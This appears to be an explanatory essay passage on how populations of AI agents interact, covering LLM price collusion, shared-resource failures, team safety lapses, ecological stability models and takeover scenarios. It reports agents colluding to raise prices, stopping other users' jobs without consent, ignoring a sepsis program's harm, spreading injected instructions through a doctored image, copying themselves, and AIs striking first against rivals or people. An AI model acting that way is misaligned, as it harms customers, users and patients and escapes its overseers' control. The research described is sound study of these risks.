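In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets did not change if only one station adopted a pricing program. If both did, margins began to rise about a year later. The stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cuts, but no quicker to match its price rises. This is consistent with the programs having learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

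The evidence is indirect because nobody observed the software or its rules. The draft classed about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9%, but both figures depend on how one identifies adopters. Competing stations may also have bought the same program, so the higher margins could come from a shared supplier rather than from separate programs that learned to collude.

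### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of training time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like the one in Calvano's experiment. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. They have since found the same result with the newer GPT-5.2.

The wording of the prompt affected prices and profits. Both versions told the agents to maximize long-run profit. One repeated this goal, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each, both versions led to high prices, but the one that repeated the goal led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. An owner could therefore unintentionally raise prices by leaving out a remark about undercutting.

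Agents with the first prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how differences between sellers affect collusion. The agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers prompted patient agents to maximize profit over a long horizon and short-sighted agents to maximize it over a short one.

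| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
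| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices rose when the number of sellers went from two to three, though adding more sellers eventually lowered them. Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that prices stayed high even when firms used different pricing agents. Diversity therefore seems to protect customers only when it prevents sellers from coordinating. For example, a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to retaliate against a price cut.

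Bichler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the information given to language models. Agents that set a new price every period and received the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high, even when the cheapest seller got every customer. In another version, two agents that received only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 periods drove the price down to nearly the competitive level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices the most in the researchers' tests. Whether the agent chose a single price or a set of probabilities made little difference.

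One of their runs resembles the Amazon spiral. A language model competed with a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without one. From the third period, the model matched the program's price. Equal prices split the customers, so the program kept making sales and raising its price, and the model followed. The climb stopped in period 21, when both reached the maximum price, and they stayed there. On Amazon, prices climbed until a person stepped in.

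Faster learners can break such an arrangement. The model lost most of the profit when it competed against a program that used its rival's prices to calculate what every other price would have earned. The program kept undercutting the model by one or two price steps, and after about 200 periods the model stopped charging its high price.

### Sharing a limited resource

Sellers that keep prices high cooperate at their customers' expense, but when agents share a limited resource, the usual problem is that they fail to cooperate. An early test with language models was GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the agents can catch 10 tons each per month forever. If each tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in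 the third. Most models of the time overfished until the stock collapsed.

Agents can also waste a resource because they reason similarly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, and each agent chose whether to request option A. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number.

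The experimenters used the same 24 numbers in both versions, and about 74% of Sol agents requested A in each, so the difference must come from how those requests were distributed across groups. Agents that see the same number presumably tend to choose alike, so too many request A in some groups and too few in others. Giving agents different numbers splits their choices within a group, much as opposing strategies cancelled out in the minority game. Gemini agents also did better with different numbers, but Haiku agents always chose A.

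In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested conflicts that people's agents could plausibly face at work or in daily life. They compared a single agent that serves every user, called a coordinator, with a team of agents, one for each user. They used 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each, and up to five models. The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could send messages.

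| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

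In a fourth setting, up to 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them made a special request, such as paying a larger share. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

The reasons differed between settings. When agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, though the users whose jobs were stopped might still object to it.

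Communication did not always help. Without messages, Opus 5 teams fell to 7% of the best possible value in the computing task. At the clinic, where they could still read shared patient notes, they reached 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them in comparable runs.

In the group orders, agents often acted on outdated information. In nearly all completed orders, another agent had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read the message before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these runs, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, because a lead can also order before reading its messages.

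A lead agent did help with the computing budget, where the team needed someone to set priorities. At the clinic, the best remedy was telling agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' result from 70.5% to 95.3%, which was higher than with the coordinator.

The coordinator is a demanding standard to compare agents against because it sees every request and can weigh them all. Strangers or rival firms would rarely agree to share one. Paliskara and colleagues also designed the scenarios to make users' wishes conflict, so the results don't show how often agents would have these problems in ordinary use.

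### Teams with a common goal

Groups of agents can produce poor outcomes even when their goals don't conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied agents that all worked for the same user. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, in about 30 runs with each of five Claude models. The manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

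One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

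The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, therefore does not show how safely its teams will handle a different task.

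The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders who kept to their own part often never tested the whole program. When they did find that it missed sick patients, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore the problem, explain it away or call it someone else's job.

This can happen even if everyone wants the problem solved. Suppose every agent benefits if somebody checks the program, but an agent that checks gives up a fifth of that benefit. An agent working alone always checks. With nine agents who decide independently, there is an equilibrium in which each checks with a probability of 18%, and 16% of the time nobody does. Srinivasan's agents faced no such loss, but the manager's division of the work gave them a similar reason to leave the checking to others.

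The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows how much each raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team and averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain in cases caught | Explained by testing, finding and fixing |
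|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
| A coder in charge of overall safety | 26 points | 76% |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15 points | 6% |
| Both the safety lead and the specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead worked mainly by restoring the missing checks. The specification apparently made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, which would explain why the specification and the safety lead worked best together. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. That counts against the hope that AIs will catch one another's errors just by reviewing each other's work.

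The explanation is less certain than the gap. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how each run had ended, and the percentages come from a regression rather than an experiment that varied only whether agents tested the program. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Opus 4.1 teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. The difference between teams and single agents was smaller for other models. In all these tests, one organization controlled every agent and could appoint a lead. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents meet in a shared workspace, there may be no one with the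 authority to appoint one.

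## Which findings carry over to large populations of AI agents

May's criterion, σ√(SC) < d, can apply to any population whose members react to one another, not just animals, as long as each of its terms has a counterpart in that population.

| Term | Among AI agents | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| S, number of species | Number of distinct agents | Count the combinations of model, instructions and memory that behave differently |
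| C, connectance | Share of pairs in which one agent's actions change the other's | Logs of messages, trades and shared files |
| σ, interaction strength | How hard an agent reacts to another | Change one agent's output and record how the others respond |
| d, self-damping | Budgets, limits and pauses that calm an agent down | Disturb one agent, hold the others fixed and time its recovery |

Agents are easier to measure than animals, because an operator can copy a whole population, change one thing in the copy and compare the results. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure of interaction strength for false claims. It uses a matrix of how much each agent's errors add to every other agent's errors in the next round, based on how often agents adopt each other's claims. Errors fade if every eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1 in absolute value.

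If agents recheck their own claims every round but adopt each false claim of another agent with 20% probability, each false claim leads on average to 0.8 new ones among five agents, so errors die out, but to 1.2 among seven, so they multiply. Adopted errors add up without cancelling, so the stability limit depends on the number of partners rather than its square root, as with mutualism in ecosystems.

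Such tests need access to all the agents. A company can run them on its own team of agents, but on the open internet each company sees only its own logs.

Self-damping is the hardest term to translate. In May's equations, it pulls a species back harder the further the species strays from equilibrium. A spending cap does nothing until an agent reaches it, so it limits the size of the swings without preventing them. Some limits make swings worse, as leverage limits and stop-loss orders did when they made traders sell into a falling market. One unrestrained agent can also matter. In the simplest of Thorne's tests, the imbalance between members has to stay below the weakest self-damping in the community. That test can't show that a population is stable if 99 agents have strict limits and the hundredth has none.

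May's terms also leave out the shape of the network. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) compares three ways of connecting five models. A network in which every model affects every other tolerates four times as much coupling as one in which a central hub connects the rest, partly because its individual links are weaker. According to the paper, its simulation only confirms the algebra and is not evidence about real AI models.

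### A million copies of one model

If a million agents react independently and are equally likely to push either way, most of their actions cancel, and their combined push is typically that of 1,000 agents acting together. If they all react identically, it is that of a million. By the formula for shared errors, a correlation of just 0.01 between any two agents raises the typical push from that of 1,000 agents to that of 100,000. So a million copies that agree only slightly more often than chance are much closer to a single species than you would expect from their number.

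Copies of a model don't have to behave alike, though. In the earlier experiments, giving each copy a different number spread out their choices, and new prompts made previously harmless Luna agents crash a market. Conversely, models from different companies made strongly correlated trading errors. Counting model names would therefore overestimate S in some cases and underestimate it in others.

How many agents a population effectively has also depends on the danger. A million copies of an agent count as a million if they draw on a shared resource, because each uses its own budget, but as one if they share a security flaw. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which a single doctored image made an agent follow harmful instructions and pass the image on. The image could spread through a network of up to a million agents, and the number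 of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubles at each step, reaching a million takes 20 steps.

### Ecology applied to banks

May worked with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England to apply ecological models to banks after the financial crisis that began in 2007. They published *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* in 2011.

One of its toy models shows how banks can endanger the whole group when each tries to reduce its own risk. Suppose two banks each own a different asset, and each asset has a 10% chance of losing so much value that its owner fails. Both banks fail 1% of the time. If each bank instead owns half of each asset, both fail when the combined losses are large enough, which happens 2% of the time. Sharing the assets makes each bank five times less likely to fail but doubles the chance that both fail.

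If N banks each hold a different asset, and each asset has a small probability ε of ruining its owner, the probability that all the banks fail is ε^N. If they all hold the same mixture of those assets, it is N^N ε^N/N!. With ten banks, sharing the same mixture makes a total collapse about 2,800 times as likely, although it remains extremely rare. Firms that all choose the most reliable AI model face the same trade-off, because each firm's agent fails less often but the remaining failures happen at every firm at once.

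The finding that more links can make a banking network safer carries over less well. If a bank can't repay 40, two creditors would lose 20 each, but ten would lose only 4 each and would survive with reserves of 5. A false claim or harmful instruction doesn't shrink when an agent sends it to ten others, because each receives all of it. Whether more connections help or harm AI agents therefore depends on whether the links divide a loss or copy an error. Haldane and May found that even among banks, forced sales and the withdrawal of loans grow worse as more banks fail.

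They recommended larger reserves, especially for the most connected banks, more variety among banks, and barriers to stop a failure in one part of the system from spreading to the rest. For AI agents, that would mean putting the strictest limits on the most widely used models and tools, and separating agents into groups with few links between them.

The physicist Neil Johnson, who later counted ultrafast crashes, objected in the same issue of *Nature*. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, he compares trusting such a model to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. Tiny changes in a model's assumptions can turn a stable system into an unstable one, so he wants the model rigorously tested against financial data before anyone bases policy on it. He also points out that traders and the links between them can change equally fast, which standard models of food webs don't cover.

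The economist Thomas Lux, writing alongside Johnson, defended the use of ecology within limits. Lux argued that economists had neglected how banks affect one another, and that similar patterns of connection can produce similar behaviour in very different systems, though he didn't want to equate banks with predators and prey.

Johnson is right about the thresholds. In the predator–prey communities described earlier, just having species update in rounds sharply lowered the size limit for stability, so regulators should not apply a number from a food web to AI agents. Lux's defence holds for mechanisms that reappear under different rules. For example, identical reactions did not cancel out in toy banks, the minority game or markets of language models, so that finding does not depend on the details of any one model.

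### Differences from species and traders

Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people. They warn that these networks could produce runaway feedback, cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts, and that agents could meet behaviour their training did not prepare them for. In one of their examples, the highest bidder in an auction pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to it, but automated bidders that learned from experience could fail to settle on that strategy. Most of the evidence on such dynamics came from small games and simple learning programs, and in early 2025 they knew of no chaos in frontier AI systems.

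Agents can be copied quickly, which makes overshooting more likely. The successful fund in Farmer's calculation took decades to grow a thousandfold. A company with spare computers can start a thousand more copies of a successful agent within minutes, and many companies could do so before any of them notices that the strategy has become crowded.

Redesign can stabilize or destabilize a population of agents. Developers can remove a dangerous flaw from every copy in a day, which is impossible with a species, but a faulty update can break every copy just as quickly. May's criterion is also less reliable when redesign is frequent, because it assumes that interactions stay the same while a disturbance dies away. If the agents' models and instructions change sooner than that, the population may never reach the equilibrium whose stability was calculated.

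Agents can also interact by changing how quickly others are redesigned. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers AI developers whose advances speed up one another's research. Suppose that an advance at either of two laboratories leads to further advances 0.8 times as large there and 0.3 times as large at the other. Each laboratory's improvements would die out in isolation, but with both effects included, each round of improvements is 1.1 times as large as the last. The calculation is a local approximation with invented numbers, but it shows why testing each developer's feedback separately could miss growth across the whole network.

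Agents can also talk and make contracts, so they could agree to share a resource before they exhaust it. But the same channels let sellers collude and errors spread. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions using the original articles, but under 60% using the versions from the eighth rewrite, although nobody had tried to mislead it.

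Foresight, too, can either stabilize prices or destabilize them. An agent that expects a crash can save money to buy at the bottom, or sell before the others do. In the forecasting experiment, Gemini made the price swings larger because it predicted the other agents so well.

Many AI agents will also lack the anchor of fundamental value, which helped to end several market crashes. A share earns income, so a low enough price gives someone a reason to buy. There may be no equivalent when agents spread a rumour or divide up work. The truth can correct a rumour, but only if some agent gains by checking whether the rumour is true.

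AI agents also usually have no exchange that can halt them all. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses, limits on how many agents interact, and rules on when models update, all of which require someone with authority over the whole population. If only some providers pause their agents, the result could resemble the stock market of May 2010, where each firm that stopped trading left fewer buyers for the rest. Dependence on a few cloud and model companies makes agents fail together, but it would also let those companies stop many agents at once.

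### Selection for selfish agents

Over time, competition changes which agents exist. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will favour selfish agents, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Natural selection occurs whenever agents differ, new agents resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others.

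An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. Suppose these extra options make the less constrained kind spread 5% faster per generation. If it starts as 1% of the population, it makes up 57% after 100 generations and over 99% after 200. A hundred generations take about eight years if companies replace their agents every month, but about four days if agents produce a new generation every hour.

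Hendrycks also expects the forces that make animals cooperate to work badly for people. Animals help partners who can return the favour and relatives who share their genes. Advanced AI systems could have both kinds of reason to cooperate with one another, but people would have little to offer them. Selection could then lead to a stable population of AI agents that excludes people.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the three conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Their paper *The Selfish Machine?* compares AI development to dog breeding, where breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select obedient ones. Engineers also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems in large steps, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes within a line of descent. Fierce competition between companies therefore need not produce selfish agents.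 They do agree that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision would be a grave danger.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which the environment determines what spreads (abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They are less confident that people will remain the breeders. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which can hide rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to copy themselves.

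In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged dogs by behaviour for millennia, and that current AI systems lack the drives of evolved creatures, but still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and want central and complete human control over AI systems' reproduction. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators would first need a measurable test for when a system has become able to evolve.

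Domestication addresses the fear that AI agents will pursue their own survival, but not the fear that they will harm third parties. A pricing agent that keeps prices high does what its owner wants at customers' expense. If owners breed the agents and others bear the harm, owners may select for the traits that Hendrycks fears. Experiments suggest that the outcome also depends on the model. In one that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents played a cooperation game and passed successful strategies to the next generation. Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often stayed below 60%.

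### When the losers don't come back

Most traders survived the flash crash of 2010 and could trade again within minutes, but Guam's forest birds had no chance to recover. A population of AI agents could also suffer permanent losses, and so could the people who live alongside it. This lowers the amount of risk that is acceptable. A market can recover from small crashes every day, but a 1% yearly chance of a permanent catastrophe adds up to a 63% chance over a century.

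This worry is most serious for AI systems far stronger than today's. People cooperate partly because nobody can do much alone. Even a dictator needs farmers, engineers and soldiers. A strong AI system might fill all those roles with copies of itself and robots, so it would lose little by destroying its partners. If attacking is also easier than defending, it could gain by striking before a rival does.

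The opposing argument is that conflict harms attackers too, because victims adapt and retaliate, and weak groups can do great damage to strong ones. Greater ability also makes peaceful alternatives easier. For example, a system that needs electricity could build its own power stations instead of seizing someone else's.

A simple game shows where the two arguments differ. Suppose two equal rivals each get 0.5 if they share the world peacefully. War destroys 30% of everything, and the winner takes the rest. A side that strikes first wins 60% of the time, and if both strike at once, each wins half the time. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

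| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Strike | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Peace is a Nash equilibrium, because attacking a peaceful rival lowers the payoff from 0.50 to 0.42. War is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. A side does better by striking if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 53%, so fear alone can start a war neither side wanted. If the first striker wins 80% of the time, attacking a peaceful rival yields 0.56 and peace is no longer an equilibrium. If war also destroys 70% of everything, attacking yields only 0.24 and peace is an equilibrium again.

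Boudry notes that arms races rarely end in permanent victory and that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. These examples suggest that deterrence can work, but they come mostly from systems that survived. AI systems might deter one another better than animals do, because an AI system with hidden copies could retaliate after losing its main computers. People can't copy themselves, so a balance between AI systems could hold without protecting people.

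Having more rivals doesn't necessarily make war less likely. The other rivals can unite against an attacker, as in Millidge's oligopoly, but each of ten equal rivals has only a tenth of the world to lose by gambling on war. More rivals also means more possible attackers. If each of a hundred systems independently has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Nuclear-armed states have avoided all-out war with one another for decades, but there are only nine of them, and in past false alarms people had at least a few minutes to find the mistake.
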